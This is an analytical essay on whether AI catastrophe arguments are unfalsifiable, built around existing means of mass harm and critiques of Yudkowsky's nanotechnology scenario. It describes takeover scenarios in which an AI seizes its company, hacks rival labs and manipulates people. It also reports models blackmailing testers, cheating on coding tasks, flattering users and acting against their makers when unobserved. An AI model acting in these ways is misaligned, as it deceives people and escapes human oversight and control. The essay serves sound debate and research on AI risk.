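# Does pointing to existing means of mass harm answer the charge that AI catastrophe is unfalsifiable?

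## The charge of unfalsifiability and the reply from existing means

For years, some researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Their argument is about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, and above all about misaligned superintelligence, which would also be far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, though several companies are trying to. If someone builds one with the wrong goals, humans might be in its way, and it might be able to remove them.

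A common objection to the claim that AI will cause catastrophe is that it is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could contradict it. ("All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it.) If today's AI systems behave well, proponents can answer that these systems are still too weak to be dangerous. If an expert shows that some imagined weapon would not work, proponents can answer that a superintelligence would think of a better one. The investor Marc Andreessen, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the AI company Mechanize have each made some version of this charge. Critics often add that proponents never say how the AI would cause a catastrophe, or that when they do, the answer is science fiction.

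Many proponents reply that pandemics, manipulation, sabotage and economic power would be enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe, and that humans already have all of these means.

"Catastrophe" can mean more than one outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted in September 2026 that some people who talk about AI "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Extinction means the death of every human, so a plague that killed nine people in ten would not qualify. Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, which could in principle happen without anyone dying. A means of harm that is sufficient for one of these outcomes may be far from sufficient for another.

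### The nanotechnology scenario

Much of the argument about mechanisms goes back to "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a June 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the earliest people to warn about AI. The essay lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work, will kill everyone if development stays on its current path. Yudkowsky argues in one item that a sufficiently capable system with a decent channel to the outside world would have little trouble gaining overwhelming power that didn't depend on human infrastructure. His concrete example is nanotechnology, machinery at the scale of molecules.

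In the scenario, an AI with internet access orders custom biological molecules from a commercial supplier and gets an unwitting person to combine them. This starts a chain of increasingly capable molecular machines. The last of these, which Yudkowsky called "diamondoid bacteria", copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, hide in human bodies and kill everyone at the same moment.

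Yudkowsky offered this scenario as a "lower-bound model", meaning that it shows the least a superintelligence could do and doesn't predict what it would do. A superintelligence, being much smarter than Yudkowsky, would presumably find something better. Proponents therefore tend to dismiss objections to the details, and critics find the argument slippery for the same reason. But the scenario still has to be achievable. If nobody, however clever, could build the machines in the time available, it doesn't establish a lower bound, and the general claim needs a different example.

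In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal checked whether the example holds up. Yudkowsky had coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" himself, and it had no matches in the scientific literature. But the idea drew on a real research program called diamondoid mechanosynthesis. Chemists normally let molecules bump into each other at random in a liquid or gas. Mechanosynthesis would instead press them into place with a tiny tool, and diamond-like carbon was the favored building material because it is so stiff. The Nanofactory Collaboration took this up in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial, self-replicating nanofactories by 2030.

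They did not get close. Almost all of the work was theoretical, and even in theory there were problems with the first step, which was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and remove the tool without pulling the atoms away. In one set of simulations, this failed four times out of five with one tool design and every time with another. A later paper reported reliable success using a more advanced simulation, but titotal was skeptical. The one experimentalist who joined, the nanoscientist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced a few poorly resolved images of the surface, after which the team switched to silicon. Asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty said "we are a long, long, loooong way" from it. titotal guessed that it would take at least 60 years at the 2023 rate of research, if it happens at all.

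That is a good answer to anyone who expected ordinary science to deliver nanofactories soon, but it is less clear how it affects Yudkowsky's argument, which was never about ordinary science. titotal granted that no law of physics rules the machines out, and the 60-year figure excludes any sudden explosion in AI capability. One commenter objected that the question is whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years, and put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about half. titotal still guessed no, because experiments take time. Either people do the laboratory work at a human pace, or somebody first has to build a specialized automated laboratory, which would itself probably take more than a few years. Both said they were guessing, and neither could name an experiment that anyone might run today to settle the question, which makes the exchange a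 very good example for critics who make the unfalsifiability charge.

The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" itself also did some harm to the case for taking AI risk seriously. titotal noted that Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement around AI risk, had cited it as grounds for dismissing the whole subject, calling the idea "patently ridiculous".

### Dropping the speculative step

The obvious move for a proponent is to stop defending nanotechnology. It is a speculative technology, meaning one that nobody has built, and perhaps the argument never needed it. One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, wished that the essay had said outright that nanotechnology was sufficient but not necessary, since weapons that already exist would let a superintelligence kill most people and reduce the survivors to no threat at all. (Yudkowsky, for what it's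 worth, has objected to putting a pandemic in nanotechnology's place.)

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, argued that capabilities arrive gradually, so before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, weaker systems will either "kill humans in more boring ways" or radically advance human research. He agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running somewhere. But if weaker systems advance research first, people get a great deal of help before the most dangerous systems exist, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky was badly overconfident about how things would end.

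The fullest early statement of the reply is probably *Stuxnet not Skynet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Skynet is the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and Stuxnet is the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's Natanz nuclear facility while feeding false information to the technicians. The post answers several well-known skeptics, including the economics writer Noah Smith, who had written that there was "no plausible mechanism" by which chatbots could end humanity. It argues that ending the world doesn't require "magical" technologies, because a good enough strategist could do it with drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots. The Spanish conquered the Aztecs with sieges and steel, and humans have wiped out most of the world's chimpanzees in about a century without trying.

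In the story that follows, an AI adviser quietly gains control of the company that runs it, gets into rival laboratories' systems, and supplies them all with profitable advances. Robots gradually take over the economy and the armed forces, and humans are helpless well before anybody dies. By this stage, according to the post, "the hard part of killing humanity" is automating the economy, because an AI that killed its workforce too early would have nothing left to keep things running. This is a real concession, since a fully automated economy does not exist. The post also refers to "fairly straightforward advances" in mundane weapons, which is a somewhat weaker claim than that today's weapons are enough, and it assumes for the sake of argument that a vastly superhuman and hostile AI has already arrived.

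Smith has since revisited the objection in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. Smith had originally reasoned that a system that can only talk could destroy humanity only by convincing people to destroy themselves, which seemed unlikely, or by teaching them how, for instance by instructing bioterrorists. In self-defense, Smith adds that this is not so different from what Yudkowsky had imagined in 2022. That seems right, since even without the molecular machines, Yudkowsky's scenario begins with an AI persuading a stranger to do something in a laboratory.

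Proponents rarely write the reply out in full. Put as an argument, with "existing means" standing for ways of causing mass harm that humans or states already possess or have already used, it runs roughly like this:

- P1. Existing means include dangerous pathogens, the manipulation of people, the sabotage of infrastructure, and control over money and production.
- P2. A superintelligence could use these means at least as well as the most capable humans can.
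- P3. Used that well, separately or together, existing means are enough to cause extinction or disempowerment.
- C1. So a misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe without any speculative technology.
- P4. Existing means have a track record, so evidence can count for or against claims about what they can do.
- C2. So the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is falsifiable.

P1 is hard to dispute. P2 nearly follows from the definition of superintelligence, but that definition covers mental work, and several of these means also require physical work, materials and access to places. The argument depends mostly on P3. "Humans can already do all of these" is true of the harms, but plagues, wars, propaganda and monopolies have a very long history, and more than eight billion people are alive. So P3 requires the AI to cause extinction with familiar tools, which no human has ever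 done.

Proponents usually leave P4 unstated, and they can withdraw it. If the evidence showed that every one of these means would fall short, a proponent could answer that they were only ever a lower bound, and that a superintelligence would find something else. The charge of unfalsifiability would then apply again.

P1 yields four routes, a route being one chain of steps from a capable AI system to a catastrophe.

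- Engineered pandemic: the AI creates a disease worse than natural ones, or helps people create it, and the disease outruns medicine. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, has lost sleep over this one. Kurtz (2025), in *Apocalypse Now?*, relays a *New York Times* column in which Bengio described the fear that an AI would engineer "some sort of super-coronavirus" to eliminate humanity.
- Manipulation: the AI persuades, deceives or threatens people into doing what it cannot do for itself, up to and including turning states against each other.
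- Infrastructure sabotage: the AI breaks into the computers behind electricity, water, transport and finance, and disables what people need in order to live.
- Economic control: the AI comes to run so much of production and decision-making that people can no longer overrule it or manage without it.

To use nuclear weapons, an AI would have to go through the people who command them or the computers that control them, so nuclear war is not a separate route to catastrophe.

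### The explanations of September 2026

Until recently, this argument was mostly confined to a small online audience. That changed on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at its competitor OpenAI. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's site, quotes his warning that AI would soon be able to "hack anything", transform whole fields of work almost at once, and gain power and resources of its own. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew far more attention after Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed it and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. The post had more than 150 million views within two days.

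The post did not say how the killing would happen. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called it vague and without proof. Forlini mostly wanted evidence about the companies, such as internal emails or projects that someone could shut down, rather than a mechanism. But Coxon also recognized that a mechanism was missing, and wrote later that month that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

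Journalists filled the gap, largely by pointing to existing means. The Axios explainer, published the day after Coxon's post, lists biological and chemical weapons, a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure, and a centralization of power that brings down civilization. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) reported for Scripps News the industry's warning that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. An Associated Press story followed on September 23, which outlets including ABC News carried as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Claims Journal's version, *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), covers nuclear war, bioweapons, runaway AI and a takeover of the internet that could reach power grids and water systems. Klare's *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026), in *The Nation*, opens with that summer's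 headlines about AI-made viruses, advice on biological weapons, and AI models that had broken into other organizations' computers.

The Axios and Associated Press lists don't include molecular machines. The Associated Press comes closest when it retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's old thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paper clip factories.

These lists mix two dangers. Axios distinguishes humans who use AI as a weapon from humans who lose control of it, but then describes a rogue AI developing weapons "for nefarious actors". The Associated Press relies on a report by the research organization RAND, which found that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards on command systems. RAND took an attack with engineered pathogens seriously, but it envisioned humans planning and carrying out the attack. Evidence that AI helps a terrorist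 is evidence of danger, but it does not yet show that a misaligned AI, the subject of C1, could do the same thing alone.

Listing familiar weapons did not convince everyone either. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and called them sci-fi.

Pointing to existing means of mass harm describes how AI could cause a catastrophe, but it may not answer a critic who asked what observation would change a proponent's mind.

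The other question is whether the reply weakens the inevitability claim, that building superintelligence with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. C1 is the weaker claim that a catastrophe could happen. Yudkowsky's molecular machines, if they worked, would leave no survivors and no time to respond. People have survived pandemics, propaganda, blackouts and monopolies, and have some practice at defending against them. A proponent who relies on these more believable means instead of the machines may therefore lose the grounds for near-certainty.

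## Which complaint the critic is making

People who call the case for AI catastrophe "unfalsifiable" mean different things. Some want to know how an AI would cause a catastrophe. Others want to know what would prove the claim wrong, or want a prediction they can check before the catastrophe. A few are tired of refuting one scenario and then hearing another. Pointing to pandemics and sabotage partly answers the first complaint. It does much less to answer the others, though proponents tend to offer it in response to all of them.

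### Nobody has said how it would happen

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many well-known AI researchers signed it. Within the week Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI who had met and respected many of the signatories, complained that they had given "no tangible scenario" for extinction. Freethink published his essay as *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*.

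Cristianini was looking for a scenario, but the Center's website listed eight broad kinds of risk, including AI as a weapon, manipulation of the news, and people becoming unable to govern themselves. He accepted that weapons were a real concern, but he couldn't see how the other risks would lead to extinction, and he thought the people making the claim should explain it. He wanted more detail even about weapons, since the website's main worry seemed to be chemical weapons, which treaties already ban, although a treaty would do little to stop an AI that ignored it. So he had already read a list of existing means, and he was asking for the steps that lead from them to extinction.

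Andrew Ng (2023) wrote in June, in *Existential Risk?*, that he didn't understand how AI could lead to extinction, and promised to talk to thoughtful people who disagreed and report back. He reported in October, in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, that the people he spoke to worried about a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon, and about an AI driving humans extinct through inattention, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He thought they amounted to "it could happen", and said he couldn't prove that it couldn't, just as he couldn't prove that Earth's radio signals won't bring hostile aliens.

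This is a very direct test of the reply, and it didn't persuade Ng, even though he heard an existing means of mass harm. It's hard to know how much detail he got, and the comparison with aliens seems unfair to the bioweapon worry, because states have run biological weapons programs that historians and biologists can study, while nobody has ever seen an alien. But Ng also moved from objecting that the stories were vague, which more detail would fix, to objecting that nobody can prove a negative, which it would not.

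### Nothing would refute it

Andreessen (2023) had put that objection more sharply in June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the position of people who fear killer AI "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He said the only answer he usually got was that he couldn't prove catastrophe wouldn't happen. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, pointed out that AI is core to many of the startups Andreessen invests in, but his questions are good ones regardless.

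The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous in the 1930s as a way to tell scientific claims from other kinds. His argument rests on a point of logic. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white". It would also prove "there is a black swan somewhere", but no finite search can refute that claim, because the swan might be somewhere nobody has looked. The claim that there is a black swan on this pond today is refutable, since anyone can walk around the pond and check.

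To refute the claim that a superintelligence would have some means of killing everyone, a critic would have to show that every possible means fails, including the ones no human has thought of. Even titotal's careful argument that diamondoid machines were decades away at best addressed only one possible means.

Suppose a proponent says that at least one of four means would be enough to cause a catastrophe: an engineered pandemic, manipulation, sabotage or economic control. That is a much better claim, because a critic can investigate each of the four. But "an engineered pandemic would be enough" means that some possible pathogen, released in some possible way, would be enough, and nobody can check every pathogen and every way of releasing it. Naming the means makes it easier to set limits on the claim, but the proponent still has to state them, such as a date, a level of AI capability, an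 amount of harm, and a result that would count as the claim failing. The research organization RAND has tried to set up a testable hypothesis about extinction.

The most extreme version of the claim is, in principle, more clearly falsifiable than the modest one. An example is "any superintelligence built with current methods will kill everyone within ten years". If somebody builds one and people are still alive eleven years later, the claim is false. Popper preferred claims like this because they rule out more. But this test requires building the superintelligence, which will kill everyone if the claim is true. It therefore answers Andreessen's question about falsification without helping anybody decide what to do beforehand. His next question was more useful: "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?"

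Andreessen's own position has a similar problem. He wrote that the idea of AI deciding to kill people is a "category error", because AI is math and code, isn't alive, and so doesn't want anything. If he means that nothing a machine does could ever count as wanting, no observation could contradict him. He may instead mean that no AI will ever pursue a goal its makers didn't give it, which one clear case would refute.

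### No predictions before the end

On May 29, 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published a communications strategy that aimed to shut down AI development. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied in a comment that MIRI's researchers "rarely provide any novel predictions" about what will happen before the catastrophe, which made their theories appear unfalsifiable. As he read them, several people at MIRI thought doom this century was more than 80 percent likely without a global pause, while his own estimate was below 20 percent. He argued that if MIRI understood AI well enough to be so confident about how things would end, it should be able to predict something that could be checked sooner.

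Yudkowsky has answered this sort of complaint by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the paths to them. Barnett called that a cop-out. Other commenters defended it with examples, some of them good. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the second in which it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Nobody can predict the moves of a top chess program either, but it will beat any human.

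Barnett accepted that some endpoints are easy to predict but denied that AI catastrophe is one of them. He objected that the chess comparison assumes that all of humanity is one player, that the AI is the other, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means everyone else loses everything. There is also no record of outcomes for superintelligence, whereas physicists know the half-life because they have watched many atoms decay, and chess programs have finished many games.

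Another commenter offered a standard that seems right. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know its color, but can say where in the sky to look for it next month. It is reasonable to ask MIRI for a few predictions that follow from its theory and not from its critics' theories, but unreasonable to demand that it predict everything about the next few years of AI.

Barnett made the point again in November 2025 with the other two founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Barnett and his co-founders say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they call a theory of AI training "functionally unfalsifiable"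 if it makes predictions about superintelligence but none about the systems that come before it.

The theory they had in mind is Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that current training methods give AI systems alien preferences, which match human preferences only by luck and diverge from them when the system becomes powerful. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list evidence from existing models, such as blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, praise of Hitler, and flattery that fed users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of this is very human bad behavior, and that it is rare. They argued that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They granted that it could be hiding its motives, but compared this to the possibility that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office.

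A LessWrong user, S.K., replied to the essay paragraph by paragraph. S.K. points out that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a fixation on spirals and got users to post about it, which doesn't look like a human motive. S.K. adds that human drives would not be reassuring anyway, given what humans have done to each other. S.K.'s most important reply is that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so even a model with terrible goals would have nothing to gain by trying. That is a fair explanation of why AI systems seem peaceful, but it also means that peaceful AI systems are no evidence against the theory, which is what Barnett and his colleagues were complaining about.

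In their essay, they count the friendliness of today's AI as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, but they also say that no evidence can count against it. These claims are in tension, because if friendly chatbots are a problem for the theory, then it predicts something about chatbots. They resolve this by saying that the two men either reinterpret the theory whenever a result goes against it or left it vague enough to fit anything. Popper said much the same about the followers of Marx, who in his view started with a testable theory of history and then rescued it each time it failed. But that is a complaint about how people defend a theory, and the remedy is to get them to commit to something in advance.

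(In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett acknowledged that he stands to profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky does from the opposite ones. He added that he had held them publicly since at least 2023, before he had any intention of starting a company.)

Barnett's objection is about the AI's motives rather than its weapons. Even if he agreed that an engineered plague would be enough to kill everyone, he would still doubt that the AI would want to release it.

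### Another route every time

A LessWrong user called Hickey complained that *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists possibilities instead of making an argument. If someone rules out one route to superintelligence or to extinction, Hickey wrote, "a new one will pop up", so no amount of evidence against the theory would ever be enough.

One person answered with a comparison to airplanes. An airplane can fail in many ways, and fixing one defect may leave a fatal one somewhere else, but nobody thinks this makes safety engineering unfalsifiable. Another person pointed out that there are many separate reasons to believe the Earth is round, and that having several makes the conclusion stronger. The airplane is the better comparison because the routes to catastrophe are different ways for one thing to happen, and each route needs its own evidence. The reasons to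 believe the Earth is round all support a single fact, and most of them would still hold if one turned out to be mistaken.

A third person asked why a critic couldn't just go through the list. Unless it is infinite, evidence can count against each item until none are left. That seems right, and the chance of catastrophe should fall as routes are ruled out. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are four independent routes and each has a 5 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. If somebody shows that one of the routes is impossible, the chance must fall, in this case to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 percent.

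A proponent can reasonably have many routes in mind and think of new ones. Hickey should object to a total that never moves. A proponent might say that the 18.5 percent already included something for routes nobody has thought of yet. In that case, a newly invented route was already counted and can't be used to raise the total again after an old one fails. A proponent who treats every scenario as a lower bound, as Yudkowsky treated his nanotechnology scenario, never has to work out how failed and new routes affect the total.

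### Does it matter if the claim is unfalsifiable?

An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. People guessed that humans could fly long before anyone managed it, because birds could. Centuries of crashes could not have refuted the claim that some machine would carry a person through the air, just as no number of white swans can refute the claim that a black one exists somewhere.

But the people who believed in flight didn't need to be sure of it, and they weren't asking anyone to shut down an industry. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the subject suggested being suspicious of uncheckable claims made with high confidence, which seems like a good rule. Barnett similarly said that he objected only to the claim that doom was more than 80 percent likely, not to the claim that superintelligence could be dangerous.

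Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast, replies more boldly that no theory is unfalsifiable on its own, only in comparison with another theory. His example comes from a cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. Suppose a pessimist predicts that the fire will spread, the room will get hotter, and the dog will die. Anyone who expects the fire to go out will soon know who was right. But an optimist who agrees that the fire will spread, and thinks the dog will be fine, expects to see the same things as the pessimist until the very end, so in that comparison the optimist's theory is as untestable as the pessimist's.

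Kokotajlo is understandably irritated, because he thinks this is roughly what happened with AI. Pessimists said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone. Most people said that it wasn't coming, and that it wouldn't kill everyone if it did. As the evidence came in, they conceded that AGI was coming, and then declared the claim that it would kill everyone unfalsifiable.

Another LessWrong user, Martin Randall, answered that falsifiability is not symmetric. "Jesus will not come again" would be proved false if he came tomorrow, but "Jesus will come again" can't be proved false however long anyone waits. Kokotajlo replied that each day of waiting is a little evidence against the prediction, and that enough days would add up. He also noted that under the major theories of cosmology any observation has some tiny chance of occurring, so strictly speaking nothing could contradict them either.

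Randall and Kokotajlo were partly arguing about the meaning of a word, which Randall was using in the ordinary way. Kokotajlo's days of waiting also add up as evidence only if the prediction gives some idea of when the catastrophe will happen. But Kokotajlo is right about what should change people's minds, because if the skeptic's and the pessimist's theories lead to the same expectations, no observation can favor either one.

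This helps the pessimist less than it might appear to. If nothing that has happened so far distinguishes a theory of doom from a theory in which AGI arrives and all is well, then anyone who is 99 percent sure of doom must have got that confidence from arguments, not observation. The same goes for a skeptic who is 99 percent sure of the opposite. And if pessimists say that recent progress in AI has made them more confident, as some people at MIRI seem to, then by the rules of probability some other turn of events would have made them less confident, and they should be able to say what it was.

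### How far evidence should move someone

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence, makes this easier to see. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI built with current methods will turn against people once it can. Then an AI model passes a very hard virology exam. If AI is going to turn against people, that result was 90 percent likely. But it was also 80 percent likely if AI is going to be fine, since capable AI is good at exams either way. The new probability is:

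(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 11 percent

Now suppose the news is that an AI model, believing that nobody was watching, worked against its makers to get something it wanted. Say this was also 90 percent likely if AI is going to turn against people, but only 30 percent likely if it isn't:

(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25 percent

The pessimist expected both results equally, but the secretive model surprises the optimist more, so it is the better test. Its negative result would also be more informative. If researchers look hard for secretive behavior and don't find it, the probability falls from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent, compared with about 5 percent if the model fails the virology exam.

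Kokotajlo's burning room fits here too. A different rival to the pessimist might think that AI will never be good at anything difficult and give the exam result a 10 percent chance. If the pessimist's theory again starts at 10 percent, the result now raises it to 50 percent. The same result is strong evidence against this rival but almost none against someone who thinks AI will be capable and kind.

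Everyone already knows that smallpox, an existing means of mass harm, killed enormous numbers of people. This is true whether or not AI ever turns against anyone, so pointing it out should not change a well-informed person's estimate of the risk. It can still help someone who had overlooked a route to mass harm correct their initial estimate of 10 percent.

### What naming a weapon answers

| Complaint | Who made it | Does naming an existing means answer it? |
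|---|---|---|
| Nobody has said how it would happen | Cristianini, Ng | Partly. Both had heard some existing means and wanted the steps that lead to extinction. |
| Nothing would refute it | Andreessen | Not alone. The proponent must also say what result would prove the claim wrong. |
| It predicts nothing before the end | Barnett and colleagues | No. They doubt that AI will have the motive. |
| A new route replaces each one that fails | Hickey | Only if the proponent stops adding routes, or lets the total probability fall when one fails. |

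Some evidence suggests that the dispute over motives and control is the bigger one. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to analyze the arguments about AI risk in hundreds of interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, then matched optimists against pessimists to find where their reasoning first conflicted. On existential risk, about 40 percent of these conflicts were over what causes what, and another 26 percent were over forecasts. Only 19 percent were over present facts, about half of what the researchers would have expected from how often the speakers appealed to facts. The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists tended to answer that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI is a designed thing and lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. The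 guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, and human coders checked the extracted arguments for only thirty speakers. But the result fits the essay from Mechanize well, since hardly anyone disputes the present fact that plagues can kill millions.

Naming a means of harm at least makes the disagreement more specific. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the optimists in the study, has considered both bioweapons and mass persuasion. He thinks defenses will keep up, and expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks spam. If these predictions are wrong, people could find out.

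### Skeptics who changed their minds

Noah Smith, who once saw "no plausible mechanism" for chatbots to end humanity, is probably the best example of a skeptic who changed his mind. In February, Smith (2026) wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humanity now had little control over its destiny. When readers asked what had changed, he answered in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, first that his rabbit had been sick and he was in a bad mood, and second that he now worried about engineered viruses, which kept him up at night.

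In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an interview with Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, Smith gives roughly a 10 percent chance of extinction or the collapse of civilization. A few months earlier he had put extinction at 0.1 percent, and he thinks he would have said about 1 percent for collapse. The comparison isn't very clean, because at one point he says his answer a year earlier would also have been about 10 percent, then explains that he means if he had known then what he knows now. He arrived at the figure partly by badgering several AI models until their estimates rose from 1.5 percent to 10.

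Smith had already listed bioweapons in 2023 as one of the ways humanity could die, so the existence of that means alone didn't change his mind. He hadn't foreseen AI that could write and run software by itself, and so do much more than give advice. The virus mattered to him once there was AI that might plausibly help make it. He also says that he had spent too long thinking about the scenarios of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which he didn't believe, and had overlooked more ordinary ones. So dropping the exotic technology did help in his case.

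Smith can also say what would change his mind back, which is what Andreessen wanted to hear. His estimate would fall if someone showed him that it will always be extremely hard to engineer a virus that deadly, or that it is extremely hard to strip the safeguards from an AI agent. People who know more about viruses have addressed the first point. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes a rebuttal by Claus Wilke, who pointed out that, unlike Smith, he has designed viruses on a computer.

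But Smith still disagrees with Yudkowsky and thinks it very unlikely that a superintelligence would choose to kill everyone. He is afraid that a human being will tell an obedient AI to do it. News of AI agents disobeying their users therefore makes him less worried, because an agent that ignores instructions might ignore that one too, and because small failures give society a warning. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite reaction. Its writer had read Yudkowsky's list of lethalities in 2022 and found it intellectually convincing, but had not done much about it. Losing control of AI within a few years felt real to the writer only after an actual incident, "the Hugging Face / OpenAI swarm thing".

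## What the scenario assumes beyond existing means

Suppose a proponent gives up nanotechnology and says that a misaligned AI could kill everyone with an engineered plague. Plagues exist, and states have run biological weapons programs. But the story also needs an AI that could design the plague, some way for it to get the plague made and released, and something to keep its computers running once the people who look after them are dead. A reader can find these extra assumptions in any scenario by asking four questions:

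1. Does the weapon exist? (The "weapon" can be anything that does the harm, including propaganda or money.)
2. Does an AI able to use it exist?
3. Does that AI have access to it?
4. Could the AI keep running after humans are gone?

"Humans can already do all of these" addresses only whether the means of mass harm exist. Nobody has built diamondoid bacteria, so the claim is wrong about them. Nuclear weapons do exist, but a scenario that uses them also assumes that an AI could get access to them.

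The question about survival doesn't apply to every scenario. An AI that only wanted control could keep people around to do the work, and an AI that didn't care about its own future could kill everyone and then go dark. But proponents usually imagine an AI that removes people in order to get on with something else, and it can't get on with anything if the power is off. (RAND counts surviving without human maintainers among four capabilities that an AI would need to cause extinction.)

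### Would human-level AI be enough?

The second question seems to require a superintelligence, which nobody has built. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that an AI no smarter than people would be enough, because there would be so many copies of it. By "defeat" he meant that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his claim covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

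Karnofsky imagined that around 2036 a company builds a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training a system like this takes far more computing power than running it, so the power that went into training could instead run a great many copies. He took his framework from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

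10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies would outnumber the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, by more than 100 to 1, and would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money, rent more hardware and grow into the billions. Karnofsky compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

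The number of copies depends on the ratio of training cost to running cost, both of which are very uncertain. If a copy cost a thousand times as much to run, there would be about 300,000 of them. One LessWrong commenter doubted the gap between the two costs and checked it another way. Language models mostly process each piece of training text once, so the money spent training a model would pay for it to generate roughly as much text as it was trained on, to within a factor of ten. This largely persuaded the commenter of Karnofsky's view, because GPT-3 was trained on a good part of the internet, and a second internet's worth of text from something as clever as a person would matter a great deal. But because the supply of training text is limited, the commenter expected the number of copies to level off while each copy kept improving.

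This limit could greatly lower Karnofsky's figure. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion words, and a person thinks at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, or about 70 million words a year. The computing power used for training would then be enough for about 214,000 years of human thought, more than a thousand times less than Karnofsky's figure. The commenter acknowledged that the limit might not hold if companies went back to reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own data by practicing tasks. Companies have since used a lot of reinforcement learning, which strengthens Karnofsky's case.

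A few hundred thousand copies of an AI might still be enough if they work fast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that at one point has 300,000 superhuman AI researchers working at 60 times human speed, which amounts to 18 million years of research every year.

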